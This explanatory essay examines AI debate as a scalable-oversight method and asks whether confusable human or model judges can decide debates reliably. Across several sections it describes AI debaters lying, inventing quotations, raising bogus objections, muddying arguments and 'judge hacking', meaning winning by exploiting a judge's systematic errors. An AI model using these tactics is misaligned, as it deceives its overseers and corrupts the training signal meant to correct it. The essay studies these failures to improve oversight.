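# Can a human judge who is easily confused be trusted to decide debates between AI systems?

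## What does AI debate ask of its human judge?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check alone. Two AI systems argue over the answer, and a judge, usually a person, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at the AI company OpenAI, set out the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Debate is part of a field called scalable oversight, the search for ways for people to keep correcting AI systems that know more or reason better than they do.

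The need for debate comes from how developers train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that earn high ratings. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves, and they can recognise success at others they can't perform, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. But some answers have flaws too subtle for a person to find. A second AI system could point out such a flaw, but its criticism might also be wrong and need criticism in turn. In a debate, AI systems carry on this exchange and a person judges it at the end.

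### The game

In its simplest form the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. The reward is zero-sum: what one debater gains the other loses, so each tries to make its own victory as likely as possible.

The judge might be asked to pick whichever debater said the most useful true thing. In this version, the debaters choose their own answers, which may be the same, so neither has to lie. Experimenters usually assign the sides instead, so that they can count how often an honest debater defending the true answer beats a dishonest one defending a false answer.

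Irving et al. illustrate the game with a person who asks two debaters where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The judge hadn't considered this and now favours Alaska. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, she resigns and Bali wins. The judge felt able to decide at two earlier points, but lacked an important fact both times. The debate therefore ends when a debater sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels certain.

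Those four lines leave out a lot, including Bali's beaches and the Alaskan summer. The full case for Bali is a tree containing every point and every possible reply, and the debate follows one path through it. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) sketches another path on which Bali also wins: Bali is too hot, but the traveller prefers hot to cold; Alaska is pleasant in summer, but it is January. With strong debaters, one path is evidence about the others, since Alice would have used a better objection than the passport if she had one. Similarly, an amateur at the board game Go cannot evaluate professionals' moves but can count the score at the end and infer that the winner is probably the better player.

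AI debate requires the judge to follow a rule that does not come naturally. A fatal objection, meaning a sound argument that is enough by itself to defeat a claim, must settle the matter even if the other side also made several attractive points. Competitive debating, by contrast, penalises speakers who leave points unanswered. Irving and colleagues foresaw that a judge might see one of a debater's points exposed as misleading and still side with that debater because another point was emotionally convincing.

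### Harder to lie than to refute a lie

AI debate rests on its inventors' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which they treat as an empirical matter that could hold in one setting and fail in another. Whether it holds depends largely on the judge, because a refutation fails if the judge does not follow it. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one.

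If the claim is true, honesty should be an equilibrium of the game, a pair of strategies in which neither debater gains by changing its own. Suppose both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and Alice considers lying. She gains only if Bob misses the lie or the judge rejects his refutation. If these failures are rare enough, she wins fewer debates by lying, so she stays honest, and the same holds for Bob. If Alice were already lying successfully, that would not last, because Bob could do better by learning to refute her. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) add in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that in training, the equilibrium is defined by the expected reward of a debater's whole policy, which is its way of playing across all debates. An occasional unlucky loss therefore does not upset it.

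Training might still fail to find this equilibrium. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters become honest, then lose the ability to expose lies because they get no practice. Lying can then win debates again.

### A judge that never slips

To see how far a limited judge could reach, the 2018 paper replaces the person with a procedure called H. It runs fast (in polynomial time, so that its running time grows only as a fixed power of the length of its input) and returns a single bit, yes or no. On its own, H answers only the questions that are easy for H. If one AI system supplies a proposed solution, H can also deal with questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. An opponent extends its reach again, to questions of this form:

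*there is an x such that for every y, H(q, x, y)*

Here q is the question, x is Alice's statement and y is Bob's reply. H(q, x, y) is true when the judge, after seeing all three, sides with Alice. Alice wins if she can find a statement the judge will accept whatever Bob replies, and Bob wins if he can rebut anything she might say. In the holiday example, x is a destination and y is a rival destination. With a thousand destinations, a person alone would need 999 comparisons to find the best. In a two-step debate the person makes only one, because Alice has already searched for the best destination and Bob has searched for one that beats hers.

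Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of turns can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The judge has little to do, for example, in a debate about how many primes there are up to a million. Alice states the total and how many of the primes lie in each half of the range. If her total is false, her figure for at least one half is false too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half. After about twenty splits, they disagree about a single number. H only has to add and subtract along the way, then check whether that number is prime.

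Irving and colleagues rightly call these results only analogies. Their theorem states that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a judge for which perfect play gives the right answer, but we can't choose how human judges behave. The formula also assumes that H applies its own standard without error at every split, including to replies that Bob considered but never made. We can infer something about "every y" from Alice's victory only because H would have judged each y correctly.

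A judge can have a standard and still misapply it. A traveller who likes heat more than scenery has a standard, and a debate about that traveller's holiday should respect it. If the same traveller reads "two weeks" as "ten weeks", they have made a mistake by their own standard. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that formal analyses of debate generally treat human judgements as defining what is correct, whereas a real person may carry out a check wrongly. They also note that a check can be easy for an algorithm and hard for a person. A person can easily compare two entries in a schedule, but may lack the attention or knowledge to check a long proof in one reading.

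### What the verdict is for

A judge's verdict can decide a single question. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two language models argued for different answers to a question, a judge read the transcript, and the judge's choice was the result. *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's public announcement of the method, compares debate to expert witnesses arguing before a jury.

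The original proposal also uses the verdict as a reward in training. Developers would run many debates and adjust the debaters towards whatever won. After training, the system can state its answer without a debate, so the judge affects that answer only through the habits that earlier verdicts rewarded. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues also suggest training a separate model to predict what the human judge would say and letting it judge most of the debates. If that model also learns the judge's weaknesses, those weaknesses will shape debates that no person reads.

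The two uses can coexist. Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, plan for an AI research agent that trains on debates both before and after deployment. When the agent finishes a research paper, its developers would also hold several debates about the paper, and use the paper only if every debate supported it.

A wrong verdict gives a wrong answer to the question being debated. If the verdict is also used as a reward to train the debaters, it teaches them to keep using the arguments that won.

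### Testing judges on questions with known answers

Debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check, which makes it hard to test. Researchers therefore test it on questions whose answers they know and put the judge at a disadvantage.

Experiments most often make the judge weaker than the debaters by giving the debaters a text or fact that the judge cannot see. Irving and colleagues describe this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". In their own small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from a few pixels. The debaters saw the whole picture, each committed to a different digit, and took turns revealing pixels. The classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time from six random pixels, while the honest debater won 88.9% of the games when the debaters chose the six pixels.

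Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used science-fiction stories to test human judges under an information gap. The debaters had read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations, which the software verified as genuine. Khan and colleagues concede that without this verification, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the false answer was right.

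Hiding a text from the judge tests only part of what a judge would have to do. Someone who has not read a story can usually understand any passage from it, but may not understand an argument from a system that reasons better than they do. For this reason, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses a gap in capability instead of a hidden text. A strong model argues about unfamiliar science and technology, and laypeople or weaker models judge.

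Experimenters also need a baseline for debate. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, in which one AI system, or a person playing its part, argues for one answer, unopposed, while the judge asks questions. The consultant argues for the true answer half the time, and the judge does not know when. The researchers intended it as a worst case of RLHF, where a person rates a single system that may be misleading them. If judges do better in debate than in consultancy, the opponent is probably helping. This is a fairly weak test, though, because a skilled dishonest consultant can leave a judge worse off than no help would. Carro and colleagues therefore also record what each judge believed before the debate began.

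### Errors that average out and errors that do not

No judge will be right every time, but the theory allows for some mistakes. Random errors vary from case to case and average out over many judgements. A tired judge who skips a line of one side's argument, for example, might as easily have skipped one of the other side's. Systematic errors recur in the same kind of case, so repetition does not remove them. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over training and worry only about systematic ones. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, explains that a procedure can reduce the noise in a judge's answers by asking more often, but where the judge is reliably wrong it has to ask different questions. Averaging helps in training, but someone who needs a single answer from one judge loses as much to a random error as to a systematic one.

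In the digit experiment, the classifier's mistakes on random pixels had no obvious pattern, but the lies that succeeded in debate clustered on the digits 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because their rules let debaters reveal only lit pixels, so an honest debater had no way to show a dark spot where an 8 would have had ink.

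Human judges go wrong for different reasons, and the reason affects what might help. A careless judge could have followed the argument but didn't pay attention. A prejudiced judge follows it but gives it too little weight because they dislike the conclusion. Psychologists call one form of this belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already agrees with it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that evaluators' biases can produce systematic errors in oversight. A confused judge is attentive and willing but still misreads the argument. Confusion can be as systematic as prejudice. If a step in an argument is hard enough, most laypeople will misunderstand it, so replacing one with another changes little.

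Michael and colleagues reviewed the roughly two dozen debates that their judges got wrong and tagged the causes, often several to a debate. In 38% the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 25% the judge had stopped after a single round. In 29% the dishonest debater had exploited a false intuition, and in 17% the judge had misread the question. Only 4% of the debates were hard to follow even for an attentive reader. Carelessness looks like the main cause, but the material made that result more likely. The debates were about invented stories, so judges had almost no prior opinions to defend, and the stories were written in ordinary prose.

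Irving and Askell report a different failure in an informal debate on harder material, a question in theoretical computer science, with a layperson as judge. The judge misunderstood the question and picked the dishonest debater. The mistake was easy to correct, but the honest debater did not know what the judge was thinking and never addressed it. For the next debate, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout.

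## How can one argument the judge misreads turn the verdict?

A short explanation would have corrected the judge in Irving and Askell's debate. Irving and colleagues consider a harder case, in which the judge cannot learn the subject in time. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, dispute a proof that is thousands of pages long and uses mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice says the proof is wrong and that its first mistake is Lemma 23.8, on page 1729. (A lemma is a smaller result proved on the way to a larger one.) Bob answers that the lemma follows immediately from Theorem 14.2 and Definition 17.6.

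The judge knows hardly any of the words in these statements, so the debaters keep narrowing the dispute until it comes down to a single logical step. Irving and colleagues give an example from category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics. In slightly plainer words, it runs:

1. The free functor from sets to groups is a left adjoint of a forgetful functor.
2. There is only one such forgetful functor.
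3. A forgetful functor has only one left adjoint.
4. Therefore there is only one free functor from sets to groups.

If Alice accepts lines 1 to 3 but rejects line 4, a judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that she is wrong. She can't then switch to rejecting line 3, and then something else after that, because she began by saying where the first mistake was.

Irving and colleagues expected this example to leave readers uneasy, and they ask whether a debater could slip in a step that looks logical but hides a flaw. Their example shows how hard that would be to rule out. Left adjoints are unique only "up to isomorphism", meaning that there may be several but they are interchangeable copies. Alice could point this out and say that line 4 therefore fails. In most proofs this would be a quibble, since any copy will do, but it could be fatal in a proof that needs one particular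 copy. Alice would word the objection the same way in both cases, so the judge could not tell from the wording whether it mattered.

A judge who doesn't understand Alice's fatal objection to a false lemma therefore accepts a broken proof. If the lemma is true, Alice has only a bogus objection, but a judge who believes it rejects a sound proof.

Length adds to the difficulty. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of a hundred statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. They suspect that people would judge arguments less well this way, although in theory the limit does no harm, just as an amateur watching a game of Go needs only the rules and the final score to tell who won. If Bob uses a term in one sense in statement 10 and in another in statement 70, no run of three statements contains both. Alice can quote the two side by side, but the judge still has to see why the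 difference matters, and each extra step gives the judge another chance to make a mistake.

### Missed flaws and invented ones

Both failures turn up in recent experiments with AI models as judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and another, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then ruled on whether the solution was right. One program should have printed 1 for the input 0, but it printed 4. The critic found this input but misreported the output as 0. The judge then drew up a table of test cases in which the program had a special rule for 0. The program had no such rule, but the judge declared it correct with 99% confidence.

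In another of these debates, a critic argued that a correct program was wrong. It traced the program by hand, skipped a step and got the wrong result. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the faulty trace. Elasky and colleagues warn that such a trace looks plausible to a judge that isn't running the program.

A judge that can't check a claim may believe it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, held debates about maths problems before a judge they had weakened by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words. The critic began making up quotations or falsely claiming that the other debater had misread the question, and these tactics easily swayed the judge.

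It can also be hard to convince a judge of the truth. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained a model to label solutions right or wrong, and it learned to label them accurately. When they instead rewarded the model for convincing the judge of the correct label, it improved only slowly. They suspect the judge was too hard to persuade or its feedback too noisy.

People make similar mistakes with arguments much simpler than a proof. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* describes an experiment by Evans and colleagues on syllogisms, short arguments in which a conclusion is supposed to follow from two statements. People called an invalid syllogism valid about 90% of the time when its conclusion was believable. They also sometimes rejected valid syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions, though this effect was weaker. A judge with no opinions about functors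 might be safer from this error than one deciding a question about diet.

### Putting numbers on the two failures

A simple calculation shows how the two failures combine. Bob makes a claim that is as likely to be true as false, and Alice always attacks it with the objection most likely to convince this judge. If the claim is false, she has a fatal objection, and the judge accepts it with probability s. If the claim is true, she has only a bogus objection, and the judge accepts it with probability b. Bob gets to reply, so s and b are the chances that the judge accepts the objection after hearing him. The judge is right when accepting a fatal objection or rejecting a bogus one, which gives:

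*accuracy = ½ × s + ½ × (1 − b) = (s + 1 − b) / 2*

We can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, to calculate how likely each verdict is to be right. If the judge accepts the objection, the chance that the claim is false is s / (s + b). If the judge rejects it, the chance that the claim is true is (1 − b) / (2 − s − b).

| s | b | Accuracy | Chance that the claim is false if the judge accepts the objection | Chance that the claim is true if the judge rejects the objection |
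|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 55% | 55% | 56% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 45% | 43% | 46% |

With s at 0.6 and b at 0.5, a verdict should hardly change anyone's mind. With s at 0.3 and b at 0.4, the judge does worse than a coin flip, and anyone who knew this should lean towards the opposite of each verdict. But they probably wouldn't know it, because researchers can measure s and b only on questions whose answers they already know.

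Accuracy here depends only on the gap between s and b, so a judge who accepts every objection scores 50%, as does one who rejects them all. Telling a judge to be more sceptical helps only if b falls by more than s does. Equally accurate judges can still need different handling. A sceptic with s = 0.3 and b = 0.05 scores 62.5%, as does a credulous judge with s = 0.95 and b = 0.7. But the claim is false 86% of the time when the sceptic accepts an objection, compared with 58% when the credulous judge does.

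The result also depends on the even starting odds. If nine claims in ten are true, a judge with s = 0.9 and b = 0.1 will accept as many bogus objections as fatal ones, because true claims are more common. A claim then has only a 50% chance of being false when the judge accepts an objection to it.

The real values of s and b are hard to estimate. The counts that Elasky and colleagues report imply that their weakest judge, after a full debate, rejected about 57% of wrong solutions and 12% of right ones. These figures probably underestimate s and b, respectively. The critics chose their own side and usually agreed with right solutions, so the judge seldom faced a bogus objection, let alone the best one. They also endorsed more than a third of the wrong solutions, and in those cases the judge had no fatal objection to accept. The calculation, by contrast, assumes that Alice can find the flaw.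 She can't do so in an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument known to contain a fatal error that neither debater can locate.

A debate can leave a judge no more accurate than chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model and one of the weaker judges that Carro and colleagues tested, was right 72.3% of the time before reading a debate and 47.5% afterwards.

### One line of argument

In an ordinary discussion, a single misreading might do little harm. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analyse debates in which each argument is independent evidence, as when someone weighs the pros and cons of a car. The judge in effect adds up the weights of the arguments, so misreading one of them spoils only one term in a sum. Imagine five independent points that all favour the true answer, and a judge who misreads each with a probability of 20% and goes with the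 majority. The verdict is wrong less than 6% of the time. If everything turns on one point, it is wrong 20% of the time. (This works only if the errors are random.)

AI debate is deliberately designed without this protection. A debate follows one line of argument, and a debater who switches to another loses. If Alice had answered Bob's case for Bali by proposing Hawaii, Bob should have won, because Bali was already a good enough reply to Alaska. This rule keeps debates short, because the judge doesn't need to hear about every lemma once Alice has committed to one. But the verdict on thousands of pages then depends on how the judge reads a single step, and if the judge misreads it, no other argument is left to correct the mistake.

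Alice also chooses which step to attack. Suppose a sound proof has a thousand steps, and each independently has a 0.5% chance of allowing an objection that would fool this judge. The judge would almost always be safe on a step picked at random, but the probability that Alice can find at least one step that works for her is over 99%. If the proof instead contains one mistake, an honest Alice has to attack it there, however hard it is to explain. Bob can offset some of the dishonest Alice's advantage by showing why a bogus objection fails. Even so, a judge's average record on mathematical steps may be little guide to b, which concerns the best bogus objection a debater can find.

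Irving and colleagues suggest a safeguard for questions that turn on several pieces of weak evidence. Each debater states how confident they are in each point, and an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated that confidence. They add that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, so the safeguard would need testing.

### Simple falsehoods and complicated truths

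Some falsehoods take much less time to state than the truth takes to explain. One critic of debate imagined that today's physics is fundamentally wrong and that both debaters know it. The dishonest debater can argue from the physics the judge learned at school, but the honest debater has to explain a new theory, and loses if the judge decides before hearing all of it.

Kovařík and Carey model this worry mathematically. In their simplified game, the debaters can only reveal true facts, one per turn, and the judge has patience for a fixed number of them. The right answer to what they call an unfair question might depend on twenty facts all being true. The honest debater has to reveal all twenty, while the dishonest debater only has to avoid helping. If each side has nineteen turns, the judge can end up completely wrong. A dishonest debater can also use distracting evidence, a fact that looks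 like a serious problem until the honest debater uses one or more turns to reveal what fixes it. In the holiday debate, the late passport was such a problem, and the expedited service fixed it. With enough of these problems, the judge's patience runs out before the honest debater has dealt with them all.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied to the critic that the honest debater doesn't have to start by explaining the new physics and can just keep pointing out flaws in the old. The honest debater names something false that the old theory implies. The opponent can deny that the theory implies it, insist that it is true, admit that the theory is a simplification but maintain that the answer still holds, or give up. The honest debater can then attack any of the first three replies. This persuaded the critic, who added that the honest debater could introduce the new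 theory gradually to explain why the old one keeps failing.

The same approach deals with the unfair question. The honest debater claims that all twenty facts are true and challenges the opponent to name one that isn't. In Shah's account, the opponent gets one try and loses if it moves to a second fact after failing with the first. Kovařík and Carey's game doesn't allow such broad claims, though they suggest that allowing them would make debates faster.

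Shah's reply works only if s is well above b on the question being debated. The judge has to recognise a real hole when the honest debater points to it, but the dishonest debater can also attack the truth, and an unfamiliar theory offers plenty to attack. A judge who has only just met the theory may find bogus holes in it as convincing as the real holes in the old one. In that case s equals b and the verdict is a coin toss. Shah accepts the general point that debate won't produce the truth where lying is no harder than refuting a lie. He also agrees that deception would succeed in a short debate about the flawed physics.

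Letting debaters raise one objection after another would not reliably improve accuracy. If Alice could raise five separate objections, each judged afresh, and needed only one to succeed, a judge with s = 0.9 and b = 0.1 would drop from 90% accuracy to about 80%, because she would have a 41% chance of getting at least one bogus objection accepted. A judge with s = 0.6 and b = 0.5 would drop from 55% to 51%. A sceptical judge with s = 0.3 and b = 0.05 would improve from 62.5% to about 80%, but only because that judge so rarely accepts bogus objections. The one-try rule is therefore sensible for most judges, but it makes the verdict depend on a single reading again.

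### Admitting ignorance and being misled

Irving and colleagues did not expect debate to settle every question. They consider it fine to admit honestly that a question is too hard, but a debater who misleads the judge could cause a disaster. For example, someone who learns that the debaters can't settle whether a proof is right can leave it alone, while someone who wrongly believes it is right may build on it.

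They would therefore have the judge reward a debater for admitting ignorance, but only if the debater can defend the admission. Otherwise debaters could use it to avoid any question. For example, Alice might say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. To refute her, Bob would have to find an advantage of Bali that no hard-to-compare advantage of Alaska offsets. Or they might debate who wins a long board game when the debate has room for only a hundred moves. Alice can say that a hundred moves won't settle it, then play for time while Bob tries to prove her wrong by winning within the limit.

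Judges can misread these arguments too. Developers would notice if debaters claimed ignorance so often that debate became useless, but they might miss a debater who should have admitted ignorance and didn't, if the opponent couldn't convince the judge. The judge's own confidence is a poor guide to whether it has misread an argument. The model that invented a special rule for 0 could have reported that it was unsure, but it reported 99% confidence.

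## How does a confusable judge change what debaters are rewarded for?

When verdicts serve as training rewards, debaters gradually learn whatever wins most often with their judge. The judge's chances of accepting the best fatal objection (s) and the best bogus one (b) therefore affect how debaters learn to argue, as well as how often the judge is right.

### When honesty pays

Take again the debate in which Bob makes a claim and Alice attacks it. A true claim survives with probability 1 − b, because Alice has only a bogus objection to it. A false claim survives with probability 1 − s. What Bob gains by telling the truth is the difference:

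*(1 − b) − (1 − s) = s − b*

Training rewards honesty only if s, the chance that Bob loses when his claim is false, is greater than b, the chance that he loses when it is true. If s is 0.9 and b is 0.1, Bob wins 90% of his debates with true claims and 10% with false ones. If s is 0.6 and b is 0.5, he wins 50% with true claims and 40% with false ones, so honesty has a much smaller advantage. If s is 0.3 and b is 0.4, he wins 60% with true claims and 70% with false ones, so training favours lying.

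A positive gap can still be too small to learn from, because each debate yields only a win or a loss. With the first judge, a handful of debates is enough to show that true claims do better. With the second, it takes about 200 debates of each kind for the gap to reach twice its standard error and so stand out from chance. If the gap were one percentage point, it would take about 20,000.

When the gap is small, a debater can also lie often and still play almost optimally. Irving and colleagues point out that no practical system will play perfectly, so debaters' behavior near the equilibrium matters. They hope that such debaters will sometimes miss an argument but won't deliberately mislead the judge, and they admit that this hope "is far from a solid argument". Suppose training stops once Bob's win rate is within one percentage point of the best possible. He can then be lying in at most 1.25%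 of his debates if s − b is 0.8, in 10% if it is 0.1, and in all of them if it is 0.01.

Irving and colleagues add that behaviour near the equilibrium depends on the judge's instructions, especially on how much the judge values a better argument compared with exposing a flaw. Kenton and colleagues, who trained debaters, instructed their judge to mark a maths solution wrong if it relied on an advanced theorem without proving it, because the debater might have invented the theorem. This removes the reward for inventing theorems, but it also penalises a debater who cites a real one without proving it.

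### Choosing the objection that works

Rewards also shape how an honest debater argues. Suppose Alice has found the real flaw in Bob's false claim, but it is so subtle that the judge would understand it only 30% of the time. She also has a cruder objection that would convince the judge 60% of the time, so switching to it doubles her expected reward. If the cruder objection is sound, the switch does no harm, and training has taught her to keep her arguments simple.

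If the crude objection is bogus, the judge still rejects false claims twice as often as before, but the objection may work just as well against true claims. Suppose half of Bob's claims are true. If Alice raises only real flaws and otherwise concedes, she wins 15% of her debates and the judge is right 65% of the time. If she always uses the crude objection, she wins 60% of her debates and the judge is right 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. Her reward has quadrupled even though the judge is less accurate. The judge now accepts Bob's claims 40% of the time whether or not they are true, so Bob has no reason to be honest either. Alice is judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. She needn't intend to deceive anyone, since training reinforces the objections that win.

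Setting the debaters against each other does not by itself create a gap between s and b. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, analyse debaters who can say anything, true or false, without penalty. A debater arguing for "yes" then looks for the words that will sway this judge, whether the correct answer is yes or no. If it uses the same words in both cases, even a judge who reasons perfectly learns nothing from them. This is a worst case, and Chen and colleagues accept that debates have informed judges in other experiments. But to inform the judge, a debate needs something the judge can check, such as the verified quotations in the story debates.

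Checkable arguments can help a great deal. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, imagine a politician who asks two economists whether rises in the minimum wage have tended to accompany higher or lower productivity. Thirty-two historical cases support one economist and eight support the other, but the politician has time to check only four from each. Both can supply four, so the politician can't decide by counting cases. Instead, the politician announces an arbitrary preference in advance, such as for countries with seven-letter names. The economist with more cases is more likely to have some that fit.

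In one of Heckett and Conitzer's rules, the judge publishes a random ranking of all possible submissions and picks whoever produces the higher-ranked one. Suppose the economist who is right has 32 genuine cases and the one who is wrong has 8. If each submitted a single case, the wrong one would win 20% of the time. If each submitted a set of four, the wrong one would win only about 0.2% of the time, because 32 cases make 35,960 different sets of four and 8 cases make just 70. However, the judge in this model never misreads a case. If the wrong economist could pass off another 24 cases as genuine, both would have 32, and each would win half the time.

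### Why a losing debater gains from obscurity

Suppose the judge scores each debate and picks whoever comes out ahead. Bob is 20 points behind. If he argues clearly, the judge's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, and he wins about 2% of the time. He could instead make an obscure argument that puts him another 10 points behind on average but raises the standard deviation to 40. He would then be 30 points behind, but he would win about 23% of the time, roughly ten times as often.

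Irving and colleagues expected a losing debater to try to make the outcome less predictable. In Go, a player who is behind may start a large fight, which worsens the expected final score but improves the chance of winning, and only winning counts. The same incentive can be useful in a debate, because the losing side may search for a subtle argument that turns out to be important. But lying and misleading also make the outcome less predictable, so the losing side has a reason to do those too. Kovařík and Carey likewise warn that a losing debater may complicate the debate on purpose.

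One remedy in the 2018 paper is for the judge to give Alice any number from −1 to 1 and Bob the negative of that number. Bob's obscure argument would then lower his average reward, so training would discourage it. But the judge has to provide more information than the name of a winner, and Irving and colleagues are unsure how to ask for it.

Graded scores also fail if a confused judge gives scores closer to the middle of the scale. Bob might get −0.8 after a clear debate and −0.1 after a muddled one, so graded scores would reward him for muddling the debate.

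### Feature debates

The unfair questions and distracting evidence described earlier come from a model that Kovařík and Carey call feature debate. A world is a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the question asks for a number that depends on them. After stating their answers, the debaters each reveal the true values of N features. The judge starts with beliefs about which worlds are likely, updates them on each revealed feature, and ends with an estimate. Each debater's reward is:

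*distance from the estimate to the opponent's answer − distance from the estimate to its own answer*

This formula does not include the truth, so a debater's best answer is whatever the judge will believe after both sides have argued as well as they can. If the question depends on at most N features, the judge will believe the true answer, because either debater can reveal all of those features alone. If it depends on even one more, as in the unfair question with twenty facts and nineteen turns, both debaters can do best by giving the false answer from the start, and then neither argues for the truth.

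On other questions, a confusable judge rewards debaters for timing. Suppose the debaters dispute whether the number of features with value 1 is odd or even, and the judge thinks each further 1 unlikely. Every time a debater reveals a 1, the judge confidently changes sides, so the last speaker has an advantage. Kovařík and Carey suggest checking whether reversing the order of speaking changes the rewards much. If it does, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth.

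All this assumes a judge whose starting beliefs match how common each world is. Kovařík and Carey suggest modelling a biased judge as one who starts with the wrong beliefs but updates them correctly. They leave the analysis to others, but note that failures that occur only in unusual worlds when the judge is unbiased might become the norm when the judge is biased.

Suppose a judge should start at even odds but instead starts at 9 to 1 against the true answer, and each independent fact in the answer's favour triples its odds. Two unanswered facts only bring the judge back to even, so an honest debater needs at least three to win. With fewer, both debaters are rewarded more for agreeing with the judge's prejudice.

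### Can scoring discourage bogus objections?

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, AI alignment researcher Abram Demski considers the harder possibility that every argument, however good, might have some bogus objection that convinces the judge. A debater who has run out of honest replies could then always make a bogus one. Ordinary scoring gives the debater a reason to do so, because conceding guarantees a loss and another bogus objection may win if it is the last word.

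Demski proposes scoring each statement as it is made. A debater gains 1 point for an objection that seems decisive to the judge, gets 0 for conceding or failing to convince, and loses 2 points whenever the other side seems to defeat it. In Demski's example, two AI systems advise someone who has found $100. The first suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move somewhere that bans pets, and recommends doughnuts for the office instead. The judge is convinced, so the second gains 1 point and the first loses 2. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious for doughnuts. This reply convinces the judge too, and the second system concedes.

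The penalty for a refuted objection has to be larger than the gain from raising it. If both were one point, a debater who raised a bogus objection would at worst break even. With a penalty of two points, a bogus objection that the opponent refutes with probability r earns 1 − 2r points on average, which is a loss if r is above one half.

The same scoring can keep an honest debater silent. A fatal objection to a lie earns the debater one point, but the debater then loses two if a bogus reply convinces the judge. If such replies succeed more than half the time, the debater does better by leaving the lie unchallenged. Demski concludes that, roughly, lying has to be more than twice as hard as telling the truth. For a general guarantee, even the easiest lie has to be more than twice as hard as the hardest true refutation.

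Shah objected in the comments that the first debater could lie, and the second would concede for fear of the penalty. Ordinary zero-sum scoring at least gives the second debater a reason to dispute the lie. Shah also argued that if every argument has a convincing objection, no scoring rule can favor honesty, because debaters face the same pattern of attack and reply whether they are honest or not. If honest arguments eventually reach a point that nobody can convincingly dispute, the honest debater gets the last word, and zero-sum scoring is enough.

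Demski conceded that the essay gave little reason to prefer the new scoring, but kept a weaker hope that even if bogus objections always existed, they might be harder to find during training than real ones. In that case, honesty could win as long as the debaters were not too good at searching.

Any departure from zero-sum scoring also risks collusion. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but thought this would make matters worse, because nobody can define honesty in advance and the debaters could agree on statements that sound consistent but are false. Kovařík gives a numerical example, which Demski quotes. A debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but with a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater will point it out if a confused judge declares a draw, but not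 if a confused judge makes both sides lose. A penalty meant to discourage confusing debates would therefore suppress some of the objections the judge most needs to hear. Demski replied that fearing collusion means thinking of training too much as a person, and that if training rewards each statement only for its immediate result, the debaters should not learn to cooperate.

Chen and colleagues have since tested a cooperative format, in which pairs of language models looked for errors in another model's answers and were told to fill in each other's missing evidence and accept correct points. The scoring gave extra weight to catching every error. For four of the six pairs, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the stronger model working alone. Cooperative debate was the only format that beat the stronger model on average.

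This is decent evidence about how to prompt models but doesn't settle how to train them. In Chen and colleagues' theory, cooperative debaters are rewarded for the information their statements give about the true answer. Developers who don't know the true answer can't give that reward. They would have to rely on a judge's opinion instead, and the collusion problem would return.

### What beginners learn

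Demski has also questioned whether a judge should rule for whichever side seems right at the end of the debate. Early in training, both debaters argue badly, so if Bob catches Alice in a lie, this is only weak evidence that Bob's answer is right. The judge may still rule against him, and he then gets no reward for a skill he needs to learn.

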